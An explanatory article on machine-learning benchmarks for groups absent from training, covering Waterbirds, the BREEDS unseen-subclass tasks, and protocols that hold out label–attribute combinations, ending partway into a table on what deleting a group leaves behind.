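# Benchmarks of subpopulations absent from training: unseen subclasses and held-out attribute combinations

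## What it means for a group to be absent from training

Subpopulation shift occurs when some kinds of example are more or less common in the data a machine-learning model is used on than in the data it was trained on. For example, a hospital might train a model mostly on scans of older patients and then use it on patients of all ages. In the extreme case, the training data contain no examples of a kind that appears in use. Researchers build benchmarks for this case by withholding some kinds of example from training and then testing on them. "Absent from training" covers several different situations, and a model that performs well in one may fail in another.

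### Birds on backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the milder form of the problem. Each image is a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of a forest or of open water. The model has to predict the *label*, which is either landbird or waterbird. The background is an *attribute*, a property of the input other than its label, and is either land or water. Examples that share a label and an attribute value form a *group*, so waterbirds on land are one of four groups.

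In the training set Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups that nobody has annotated, lists the counts for the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| **Waterbird** | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

The usual way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but 60.0% on the group it handled worst, which is its *worst-group accuracy*. The table shows why there is a gap.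 A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right, so relying on it adds little to a model's average loss.

### Small proportions and zero proportions

The *source* is the distribution that supplies the training examples and the *target* is the one that supplies the test examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write both as mixtures of the same groups:

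$$P_{\text{src}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{tar}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the group's proportions in training and test, each summing to one over all groups. For waterbirds on land, $\alpha_g$ is 0.012. Sagawa and colleagues placed half the test birds of each type on each background, which raises the group's share to 642 of 5,794 images, so $\beta_g$ is 0.111. Only the proportions change, because each $P_g$ is assumed to be the same in training and test. A waterbird in a forest, for example, has to look the same in both. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, for inputs with any number of attributes.

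The average loss that ERM minimizes splits up the same way. It equals $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f)$, where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of a model $f$ within group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% in this average. Sagawa and colleagues also trained with Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of the worst training group instead of the average, and added a strong penalty on large network weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, against 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty. The same 56 photographs were therefore enough to train a far better classifier than ERM had found.

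Rarity comes in degrees, and a group's share of the training data is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy on that group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. This is a smaller share than that of the smallest group in Waterbirds, but it amounts to 1,387 photographs. ERM's worst-group accuracy is nonetheless lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds, at 41.1%.

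Suppose the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land are deleted from the training set and the test set is unchanged. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its running example and distinguishes it from the usual problem, in which every group supplies some data but some groups supply much more than others. The source's *support*, the set of groups with non-zero probability, has shrunk from four groups to three, so the fourth term drops out of the sum. Two classifiers that agree on the three remaining groups but give opposite answers on every waterbird on land have identical training loss, and no reweighting of the remaining images can separate them. With the 56 photographs, one could also compare waterbirds on land in the source with those in the target. Without them, nothing in the source bears on whether the assumption about $P_g$ holds for that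 group.

### An empty cell and an empty column

Suppose that the test set also gains some birds photographed in a desert. The training counts are then:

| | Land | Water | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 | 0 |
| **Waterbird** | 0 | 1,057 | 0 |

Landbirds on water are still a rare group. Waterbirds on land are now a *held-out combination*, because the training set contains many waterbirds and many land backgrounds but no image with both. Desert is an *unseen value*, since no training image has that background. In a table of training counts with backgrounds as columns, a held-out combination is a zero cell whose row and column both contain nonzero counts, while an unseen background makes its whole column zero.

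The formal version uses the Cartesian product, which is the set of all pairs that one can form by taking one item from each of two lists. The labels seen in training are landbird and waterbird, the backgrounds seen are land and water, and their product has four members. The pair (waterbird, land) is one of the four, although it lies outside the support. The pair (waterbird, desert) is not in the product at all. Mahajan and colleagues state this for any number of attributes. Write $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ for the groups in the two supports and $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ for the product of all the values seen in training. A *compositional shift* is then one where

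$$\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \not\subset \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}} \quad\text{but}\quad \mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \subset \mathcal{Z}^{\times}$$

If a training set has no desert images, (waterbird, desert) is a case of an unseen value. Adding just ten photographs of landbirds in a desert makes desert a seen value, so (waterbird, desert) becomes a held-out combination.

The distinction matters because it changes what a model can learn from the training data. For the held-out combination, the training images show waterbirds and forests separately, and one can ask whether that is enough for a model to recognize them together. For the desert, no training image shows the background at all. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, call a problem compositional only if every component in the test has occurred in training. Otherwise, they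 call it interpolation or extrapolation. A model might still handle a desert if it has learned to ignore backgrounds in general. Wiles and colleagues allow for this in their definition of "unseen data shift", their name for the case of unseen values. They require the training data to contain at least two values of the attribute, because a model that has seen the attribute vary can learn to disregard it.

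Wiles and colleagues also treat unseen data shift as a special case of "low-data drift", in which some attribute values are rare in training and common in the test. This is mathematically correct, since a small probability can shrink to zero, but it obscures how different learning from 56 photographs of a group is from learning with none.

Whether a group counts as absent from training depends on how finely one divides the attribute values. In Waterbirds, "land" means bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. An annotator might reasonably label a desert as land, and the table would then have no empty column. The gap would still exist within a cell, because the group "landbirds on land" would contain desert images in the test set but none in training, and its $P_g$ would differ between the two.

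### Four basic shifts

Yang and colleagues sort subpopulation shifts into four basic types. They split an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the label (the bird itself), and attributes $a$ (the background). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label $y$ as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

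They assume that the core factor is the same in training and test, so problems can come only from the attribute factor or the class factor $P(y)$.

| Shift | Condition in training | In the original Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | 95% of waterbirds are on water, against 26% of all birds |
| Attribute imbalance | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | 3,554 land backgrounds, 1,241 water backgrounds |
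| Class imbalance | $p(y) \gg p(y')$ | 3,682 landbirds, 1,113 waterbirds |
| Attribute generalization | $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some $a$ that has non-zero probability in the test | None |

The types can occur together. Yang and colleagues count Waterbirds under the first three, and it falls under the fourth only if someone removes a group from the training data or adds a new background to the test set.

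The zero in the fourth condition can make the formula undefined. An example is an image of a bird that is clearly a waterbird, on a land background. With 56 such images in training, the middle factor is an ordinary ratio. With none, its numerator is zero, and its denominator is also zero because those core features never occur with any other label, so the source distribution does not determine the label. Mahajan and colleagues instead assume that the groups overlap, so that any image could in principle have come from any group. The source distribution then does determine an answer, but a bad one, because a classifier that learns to predict the group perfectly gives the missing combination a probability of exactly zero.

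The fourth condition covers both kinds of absence because it mentions a label. If a background has zero probability for only one label, the table has an empty cell, and if it has zero probability for every label, the table has an empty column. Yang and colleagues classify datasets by whether any test group is missing from training, which does not separate the two kinds. Three of their twelve datasets have such a group. NICO++ lacks certain pairings of object and setting in training, ImageNetBG tests on backgrounds that training did not contain, and Living17 comes from BREEDS, a family of benchmarks with known classes and unseen subclasses. An average over these three datasets therefore mixes the two kinds of absence.

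The term "spurious correlation" can also mislead. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates it with training data that contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and test data spread evenly over all shapes and colours. Six of the nine pairings are therefore absent from training. By the definitions above, this is a severe compositional shift, since a model could predict shape perfectly in training from colour alone. In Waterbirds, by contrast, 240 training examples break the correlation. Reported robustness to spurious correlation may therefore refer to groups that were rare in training or absent from it, and readers need the group counts to know which.

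### Unlabelled groups, new classes, new sources

A group can also be present in the training data but unmarked. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, study the case where all groups occur in training but the developers know only some of them. If the 56 waterbirds on land lost their background annotations, those images would still contribute their 1.2% to ERM's average, and only methods that need the annotations would suffer. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission from Group DRO's list has one of two results. Either ERM was already optimal for the shortened list, so Group DRO gains nothing there, or some optimal solution for the shortened list does worse than ERM on the omitted group. This does not show that every omission does harm. Their remedy looks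 for examples to which an ERM-trained model gives a low probability of the correct label and concentrates a correction there, so it cannot find a group that has no examples in the training data.

Zero-shot learning deals with new classes. In the bird table, a new class such as bats would be an empty row, and the classifier would have to give an answer it had never seen an example of. It can do this only with outside information about the class, such as a written description. In attribute generalization, the list of possible answers stays fixed, so the correct answer for a waterbird in a desert is still "waterbird".

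Domain generalization, where a model has to work on data from a new source, is harder to distinguish from these cases. Wiles and colleagues treat the hospital that took a mammogram as an attribute like any other, so a new hospital is an unseen value. In practice, though, a hospital combines many properties, which may include different equipment and, for tissue samples, different staining. Some of these properties may be familiar from other hospitals and some may be new, so one unseen hospital can contain both new combinations and unseen values. Which one a researcher reports will depend on how detailed the annotations are.

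### Is a Dalmatian new?

The same difficulty arises with a single animal. Suppose the training set has a "dog" class with papillons and several other breeds but no Dalmatians, and a "big cat" class that includes leopards. The test contains Dalmatians, and their correct label is "dog".

The same photographs of Dalmatians can count as an unseen value or a held-out combination, depending on which attributes describe them. If the training set contains leopards and other dog breeds but no Dalmatians, then Dalmatian is an unseen value of the breed attribute. It is also a held-out combination of body shape and coat, because the model has seen dog shapes on the other breeds and spotted coats on the leopards.

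Wiedemer and colleagues treat this problem abstractly, defining a compositional process as one that produces components separately and then joins them. They note that a process can have more than one such decomposition, and that every process has a trivial one. Their guarantee of generalization holds if at least one decomposition meets its conditions. So we cannot say whether the Dalmatian is a new combination until we have listed the attributes.

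Not every list of attributes will do. Treating a Dalmatian as a new combination of dog shape and spotted coat is useful only if a leopard's rosettes and a Dalmatian's round spots count as the same value of "coat", which is doubtful. Shape and coat together must also determine what the animal looks like, apart from the variation expected within a group. The two readings also imply different errors. If spots occur in training only on leopards, and the model treats coat as a component, its errors on Dalmatians should lean towards "big cat", and adding other spotted animals to the training set should reduce that tendency. If a Dalmatian is just an unfamiliar breed to the model, there is no particular reason to expect errors in that direction.

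The question does not arise for Waterbirds, because its makers assembled each image from a bird and a background and so know that this decomposition is the true one. The Dalmatian images were not assembled from a shape and a coat. For Living17, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "difficult to define the notion of an 'attribute'". With such benchmarks, it is safer to go by what the builders withheld. They withheld a subclass, so the Dalmatian counts as an unseen value, and the claim that a model recognized it by combining a dog's shape with a leopard's spots needs separate evidence.

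## BREEDS: known classes, unseen subclasses

The Dalmatian example comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2021). Testing a model on such cases requires a dataset that records the breed in each photograph, and most datasets record only the class. *BREEDS* avoids the need to annotate breeds by starting from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose thousand classes include bloodhounds, papillons and many other dog breeds. If one merges these breeds into a superclass, "dog", and asks the model for the superclass only, the original labels identify the subclasses. Some breeds can then go into the source and others into the target.

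In BREEDS, the source and target images come from the same dataset, and the choice of subclasses is the only intended difference between them. When researchers instead test a model on a second dataset, a drop in accuracy may come from different cameras, websites or labelling instructions.

### Repairing the hierarchy

Merging classes requires a rule for which ones belong together. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning, but that hierarchy is poorly suited to photographs. It groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch, so a node's depth is a poor guide to how specific it is. A node can also have several parents, which would give one photograph two correct answers.

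Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with superclasses that Huh and colleagues derived from WordNet in 2016 by automatic clustering. One superclass, "organism", spans the whole animal kingdom, while another, "produce", is much narrower. "Covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes, including the knee pad.

They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, following two principles. Classes should be together because they look alike, and nodes at the same depth should be about equally specific. Four operations were enough:

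- *Collapse a node*: remove it and attach its children to its parents. This takes out redundant levels.
- *Insert a node above*: add a dummy parent, which pushes a node one level down.
- *Delete a node*: remove it with all its connections. This was for abstract nodes such as "covering".
- *Add an edge*: connect a node to a new parent. This rehouses the children of deleted nodes.

BREEDS also dropped some ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere in the hierarchy. In the resulting tree, every node has a single parent, and "dog", "cat" and "flower" are at the same depth.

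### Building a task

The remaining steps are automatic once the user picks a part of the tree and a depth. Every node at that depth becomes a superclass if it has enough ImageNet classes below it. The program draws the same number of subclasses at random for each superclass and assigns half to the source and half to the target. Within each subclass, it keeps ImageNet's division into training and test photographs. Equal numbers of subclasses keep the superclasses roughly balanced, so there is almost no class imbalance, which is another of the shifts in Yang and colleagues' scheme. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally difficult.

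Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way, each named after its part of the tree and its number of superclasses:

| Task | Depth | Subclasses per superclass | In source / in target | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 20 | 10 / 10 | mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 8 | 4 / 4 | carnivore, fruit |
| Living-17 | 5 | 4 | 2 / 2 | bear, ape |
| Non-living-26 | 5 | 4 | 2 / 2 | fence, ball |

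Each subclass belongs to only one superclass; a polar bear, for example, is always a bear. If subclass is treated as the attribute, BREEDS can therefore test only unseen attribute values, not held-out combinations of superclass and subclass.

For the class "bear" in Living-17, the random split put sloth bears and American black bears into the source, and polar bears (ImageNet calls them ice bears) and brown bears into the target. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a later paper that uses this task, lists 44,200 images for training and validation and 1,700 for testing. That is an average of 1,300 for each source subclass and 50 for each target subclass. A model therefore learns "bear" from about 2,600 photographs of mostly black animals and is tested on 100 photographs of white and brown ones. A rule based on dark fur would fit many of the training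 photographs as well as one based on body shape. The source images for "fox" include Arctic foxes, which are white in winter, so a model that relies on coat colour would make few training errors but might well label a polar bear as a fox.

### The human baseline

A target subclass is a fair test only if people can tell from its images which superclass it belongs to. Santurkar and colleagues checked this with annotators from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator saw 20 source images from each of two superclasses, then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. The new images came from target subclasses in the main condition and from source subclasses in a control condition. The researchers paired every superclass with three others chosen at random and gave each task to three annotators.

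The groups had no names, so an annotator had to work out from 40 pictures what each group had in common. If the labels had been "bear" and "fox", an annotator who knew the words could have placed a polar bear without comparing it to the examples. Leaving out the names puts the annotator closer to the position of a model, for which "bear" is only an output number. The design also tests the superclasses themselves, because a category like "covering" would be hard to infer from 20 pictures of umbrellas, roofs and pyjamas.

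Annotators did well on new source images and, according to Santurkar and colleagues, only slightly worse on target images. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give a figure for the drop. Annotators were also more accurate on the BREEDS superclasses than on comparable superclasses from the automatic clustering, even when no subclass was new.

The annotators had seen the target subclasses before, even though the names were withheld and the 40 examples left those subclasses out. Anyone shown 20 bears will recognize them as bears, and most adults have seen pictures of polar bears. The human scores are therefore good evidence that people can sort these photographs, but much weaker evidence of what a learner could achieve from the source images alone.

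### How the networks did

The original model results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover six image networks of the 2010s: AlexNet, VGG-11, three sizes of ResNet, and DenseNet-121. Santurkar and colleagues trained each one on the source by ERM, for 300 passes over the data on the two Entity tasks and 450 on the other two. These are the published accuracies for ResNet-50, the largest of the ResNets, in percent:

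| Task | Source | Target | Drop (points) | Target, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 76.6 |

Accuracy dropped by more than 30 points for most combinations of network and task. The drop was smallest on Entity-13, where the ResNets lost 28 to 29 points. Entity-13 has the most training subclasses per superclass, but it also has the fewest possible answers, so the reason for the smaller drop is unclear. The 95% confidence intervals on target accuracy are at most ±2.4 points, far too narrow to explain such drops.

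The networks still did much better than guessing, which would score about 6% on Living-17 and 4% on Non-living-26, so much of what they learned from some subclasses carried over to others. Source accuracy was fairly even across superclasses, but the drop in accuracy on unseen subclasses varied widely. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that the networks may be more sensitive to a change of subclass in some superclasses.

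Networks with higher source accuracy tended to keep a larger fraction of it on the target. This is a stronger finding than a correlation between the two accuracies, which would appear even if every network lost the same fraction. However, the finding is based on six architectures. The confidence intervals for the three ResNets overlap on every task, so the trend depends on the wider range of architectures, from AlexNet upwards.

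To compare networks with people, Santurkar and colleagues took their best network, DenseNet-121, and looked only at the probabilities it gave to the two superclasses in a pair. It was far more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. This two-way test is much easier than the one in the table. If the network's first choice for a polar bear is "fox" and its second is "bear", it is wrong in the 17-way test but correct when the pair is bear and crab. The 34-point drop on Living-17 therefore doesn't measure how far the networks were behind people.

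The last column of the table helps show which part of the network fails. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the final layer on the target's training images, keeping the rest of the network fixed. This recovered about four fifths of ResNet-50's drop from source accuracy on Living-17, and a little under three fifths on Entity-13. Networks trained entirely on the target did even better.

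So the representation already contained much of the information a classifier needs to tell polar bears from foxes, even though the network had trained on neither polar nor brown bears. Training on the source images had not produced final-layer weights that used this information correctly. Retraining helps diagnose the problem but does not solve it, because polar bears are no longer an absent subclass once they are in the training data. The researchers also chose the learning rate for retraining by test accuracy, which makes the retrained figures slightly too favourable.

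### Training methods that alter the images

Researchers already had several training methods for making networks less sensitive to changes in an image. Each one makes some kind of feature less useful during training, which pushes the network towards others, and those might happen to suit the unseen subclasses better. Santurkar and colleagues tried four:

- *Adversarial training* changes each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the loss. A limit $\varepsilon$ controls the size of the change.
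- *Stylized training* uses a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which encourages the network to rely on shape.
- *Gaussian noise* adds random noise to the pixels.
- *Random erasing* blanks out a rectangle covering between 2% and 33% of the image, in half of the training images.

Since these methods can also reduce source accuracy, the comparison uses *relative accuracy*, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. Standard training gave ResNet-18 a source accuracy of 92.01% and a target accuracy of 58.21% on Living-17, so its relative accuracy was 63.3%. The published accuracies for this network give the following relative accuracies, in percent:

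| Training | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 68.5 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 66.2 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.2 |
| Random erasing | 69.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.2 | 48.3 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| Stylized | 65.3 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 42.8 |

Random erasing on Entity-13 produced the largest gain in the table, 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Adversarial training did a little better with ResNet-50, raising relative accuracy by up to 1.9 points on Entity-13 but lowering it on Living-17. Gaussian noise and stylized training lowered ResNet-18's source accuracy by between 10 and 17 points and reduced its relative accuracy as well. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for these tasks, which seems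 plausible for animals with fur, scales or feathers.

Adversarial training compares better with standard training after the last layer is retrained on target data. On Living-17, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) was two points behind the standard model before retraining but reached 87.2% afterwards, against 86.0%. The difference is small, but the same reversal occurred on Entity-30. Adversarial training may therefore produce somewhat better representations without helping the final layer use them on unseen subclasses. All four methods make new versions of the source images, such as a black bear with noise or a missing rectangle, so they add no new subclasses.

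### Is a parking meter a timepiece?

The superclasses might cause some of the drop. The manual edits left several odd groupings in the lists that Santurkar and colleagues publish. In Entity-30, the source images for "footwear" show clogs, loafers, running shoes and maillots (swimsuits or dancer's tights), and the target images include knee pads and Christmas stockings. In Non-living-26, the source timepieces are digital watches and stopwatches, and the target ones are digital clocks and parking meters, though many people would also fail to recognize a parking meter as a timepiece.

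A more sensible label for parking meters would add at most about 1.7 points to ResNet-50's accuracy on Non-living-26, compared with a drop of 46.3 points. Parking meters are one of 52 target subclasses, so they make up 1.9% of the test. The bound assumes that ResNet-50 got every parking meter wrong and would have reached its source accuracy of 88% on them with the better label.

A stricter critic might also object to classing recreational vehicles as buses, police vans and ambulances as cars, tractors and forklifts as trucks, kimonos and vestments as coats, and stone walls as fences. Together with parking meters, these nine subclasses could account for at most 15 points, or a third of the drop. They would account for that much only if the network misclassified every image in all nine, which is unlikely.

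Entity-30 has 120 target subclasses, each worth at most 0.7 points, so knee pads and Christmas stockings could account for 1.5 of the 38 points. Odd subclasses in the source are harder to assess because they can cause errors on other subclasses. A network that learns from maillots that swimwear is footwear may misclassify swimming trunks, which are in the target for "garment". But even if the maillots made the network fail completely on swimming trunks and all four target subclasses of footwear, accuracy would fall by less than 4 points.

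Other label choices make the test easier because the target subclasses look much like the source ones. "Digital computer" has laptops in the source and notebooks in the target. In Entity-13, "produce" has corn in the source and ears, the seed heads of cereals such as corn, in the target.

Living-17 also suggests that odd labels are a minor cause of the drop. Its superclasses are all animals, and its labels follow biology fairly closely, although coyotes count as wolves. ResNet-50 still lost 34 points. On Non-living-26, which also has two source subclasses per superclass, it lost 12 points more. Some of that extra loss may come from defining categories by an object's use, and some from having 26 possible answers instead of 17.

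### Close and distant relatives

No BREEDS split includes training data on the target subclasses, but some splits are much harder than others. In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the random splits of Entity-13 and Entity-30 with deliberately easy and hard ones. Source and target subclasses share a parent in the tree in the easy ("good") splits and are far apart in the hard ("bad") ones. With mammals, for instance, an easy split might put some dog breeds in the source and others in the target, while a hard one might put all the dogs in the target.

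Source accuracy was about the same for every split, but target accuracy varied considerably and was lowest for the hard splits. After the researchers retrained the last layer on target images, target accuracy was also about the same for every split. A hard split therefore seems to make the last-layer weights learned on the source fit the target worse, without making the network's representation much worse.

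Unseen subclasses vary in how far they are from their nearest relative in training, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the split. This applies especially to Living-17, where only two training subclasses represent each superclass. If the split had put a black bear and a white bear in the training set, a network would have been less likely to rely on coat colour.

*Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, the guide to the software library that contains the benchmarks, explains how to request random, good or bad splits. In its sample code, the line that should load the target images calls the source dataset instead. Anyone who copies it will test on the training subclasses and find almost no drop in accuracy, so an implausibly high target score is worth checking for this error.

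### Work since 2025

Recent papers still use the disjoint splits, but few repeat the original experiment. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) comes closest. Ordinary, discriminative classifiers estimate the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier instead learns what images of each class look like, then picks the label under which the image is most probable. It cannot rely on a single feature that separates bears from crabs, because its training objective covers the rest of the image too.

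The paper trained generative classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30, so they had no earlier exposure to the target subclasses, and compared them with the networks that Santurkar and colleagues had tested. At equal source accuracy, the generative classifiers had higher target accuracy on both tasks, with a much larger advantage on Entity-30. This is the clearest recent sign that the choice of method matters when a subclass is absent from training. The baselines date from the original BREEDS paper, so the comparison doesn't show how newer discriminative networks would perform.

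*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles* includes Living-17 in a study of worst-group accuracy. Living-17 has no attribute annotations, so the natural groups are its 17 superclasses, with 100 test images each. An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the lowest of 17 such measurements tends to be too low. Small differences in worst-group accuracy on Living-17 are therefore weak evidence. ImageNet's labels identify the target subclasses, so one could also compute accuracy on the worst of them, but each has only 50 test images.

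Other papers use the splits to study different problems. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) tests models that learn from only 4, 8 or 16 images on Living-17 and Entity-30. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates how well a model will perform under a shift. It uses all four tasks, with both familiar and new subclasses, along with newly collected photographs and artificially corrupted ones. The effect of a new subclass can therefore be compared with that of a new or corrupted photograph.

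*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) studies calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for unseen subclasses because if a model labels a polar bear as a fox, low confidence can warn the user that the label may be wrong. The paper uses Living-17 and Non-living-26, with the usual two seen and two unseen subclasses per superclass. It compares how unseen subclasses affect confidence with how image corruptions do, after tuning the corruptions to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

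It also adds a much larger benchmark, ImageNet-25, with 25 superclasses, 383 seen subclasses and 3,872 unseen ones. Another dataset groups species by biological order, so an unseen subclass is a new species within a known order. This avoids disputes like the one over parking meters, although two species in the same order can still look very different.

These papers train on different data and measure different things, so no single newer accuracy replaces the 58% on Living-17 or the 42% on Non-living-26. Those figures remain baselines for ResNets trained by ERM on the source data alone, and generative classifiers have since improved on the original networks at equal source accuracy. Models pretrained on large image collections may score far higher, but their pretraining data probably included the held-out subclasses, such as polar bears.

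### The same tree with nothing held out

A paper can use the BREEDS hierarchy without testing unseen subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder variant in which source and target contain the same subclasses in different proportions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) does something similar. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and is designed so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses a calibration set of labelled examples to determine how large the sets must be.

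Wang and colleagues used nodes at depth 3 of the tree as domains. One setup had 26 domains with three ImageNet classes each. They generated 100 test mixtures with random proportions of the domains, many of them very uneven. On some mixtures, the standard method's prediction sets contained the correct label less often than the 95% target. Their methods, which estimate the domain proportions in the test data and weight the calibration examples accordingly, met the target across the mixtures. But the result isn't evidence about unseen subclasses, because only the domain frequencies changed: every test domain also occurred in the calibration set, and the networks had already trained on ImageNet.

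Their formula shows why the difference matters. Let $\hat\lambda_k$ be the estimated share of domain $k$ in the test, $n_k$ the number of calibration examples from that domain, and $m_k(q)$ the number of those whose score is at most $q$, where a higher score means that the correct label fits the model's prediction less well. The method takes the smallest threshold $q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_k \hat\lambda_k \, \frac{m_k(q)}{n_k + 1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

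where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 5%. Suppose that the whole test comes from one domain. With 19 calibration examples from it, the left side can reach 19/20, which is just enough. With no examples, both $m_k$ and $n_k$ are zero, so the left side is zero for every threshold, however much weight the domain receives.

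## Held-out combinations of label and attribute in real data

BREEDS tests only unseen values. Testing held-out combinations requires data in which every example has a label and an attribute, and most combinations of the two occur. Waterbirds and several similar benchmarks meet these requirements, but their standard training sets contain every combination. Researchers therefore either remove a combination or use a dataset that already lacks some.

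### Dropping one group

Mahajan and colleagues delete one group's examples from the training and validation sets and leave the test set unchanged. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, so keeping the group there would let them tune the model to it. They repeat this for each group, restoring the deleted data each time, so Waterbirds, which has four groups, gives four tests.

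Each test produces a worst-group accuracy, and the headline score is the average of these. Let $f^{\neg z}$ be the model trained without group $z$, and $A_g$ its accuracy on test group $g$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}^{\times}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\times}} \min_{g} A_g\left(f^{\neg z}\right)$$

The minimum covers all test groups, including those the model trained on, so a low score doesn't prove that the model failed on the missing group.

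Mahajan and colleagues apply this protocol to five datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Largest / smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4 | 4,795 | 3,498 / 56 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Female or male | 4 | 162,770 | 71,629 / 1,387 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 4 | 2,276 | 789 / 196 |
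| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 67,376 / 1,521 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Which of eight identities the comment mentions | 16 | 148,304 | 31,282 / 1,003 |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the "waterbird" label in Waterbirds covers seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, and that the water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes. If the group of waterbirds on land backgrounds is removed from the training set, no training image shows a mallard in a forest. In CelebA, the removed group might be blond men.

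MetaShift has the same form as Waterbirds, but its photographs are not composites. Its cats are more often indoors and its dogs outdoors, so cats outdoors would be a natural group to hold out of training. The groups in MetaShift are also much closer in size than those in Waterbirds.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second, called the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, which Sagawa and colleagues define as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and often used these words in contradictions. Dropping entailments with negation from the training set leaves no hypothesis that contains one of these words and follows from the first sentence.

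CivilComments is a set of comments from online forums. Its identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A dropped group might be toxic comments that mention Muslims. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) notes that these groups overlap, which makes them harder to remove cleanly. For example, a toxic comment about Muslim women belongs to both the "female" and the "Muslim" group. If it is listed only under "female", it stays in training after the Muslim group is dropped. If it is listed under both, deleting it also removes part of the female group. A clean test would delete every toxic comment that mentions Muslims, wherever it is listed, and report how much the other groups shrank.

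### What the deletion leaves behind

Deleting a group also changes the size of the training set, the balance between labels and the correlation between label and attribute. These are the consequences in Waterbirds:

| Dropped group | Images dropped | Images left | Left with the same label | Left with the same background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
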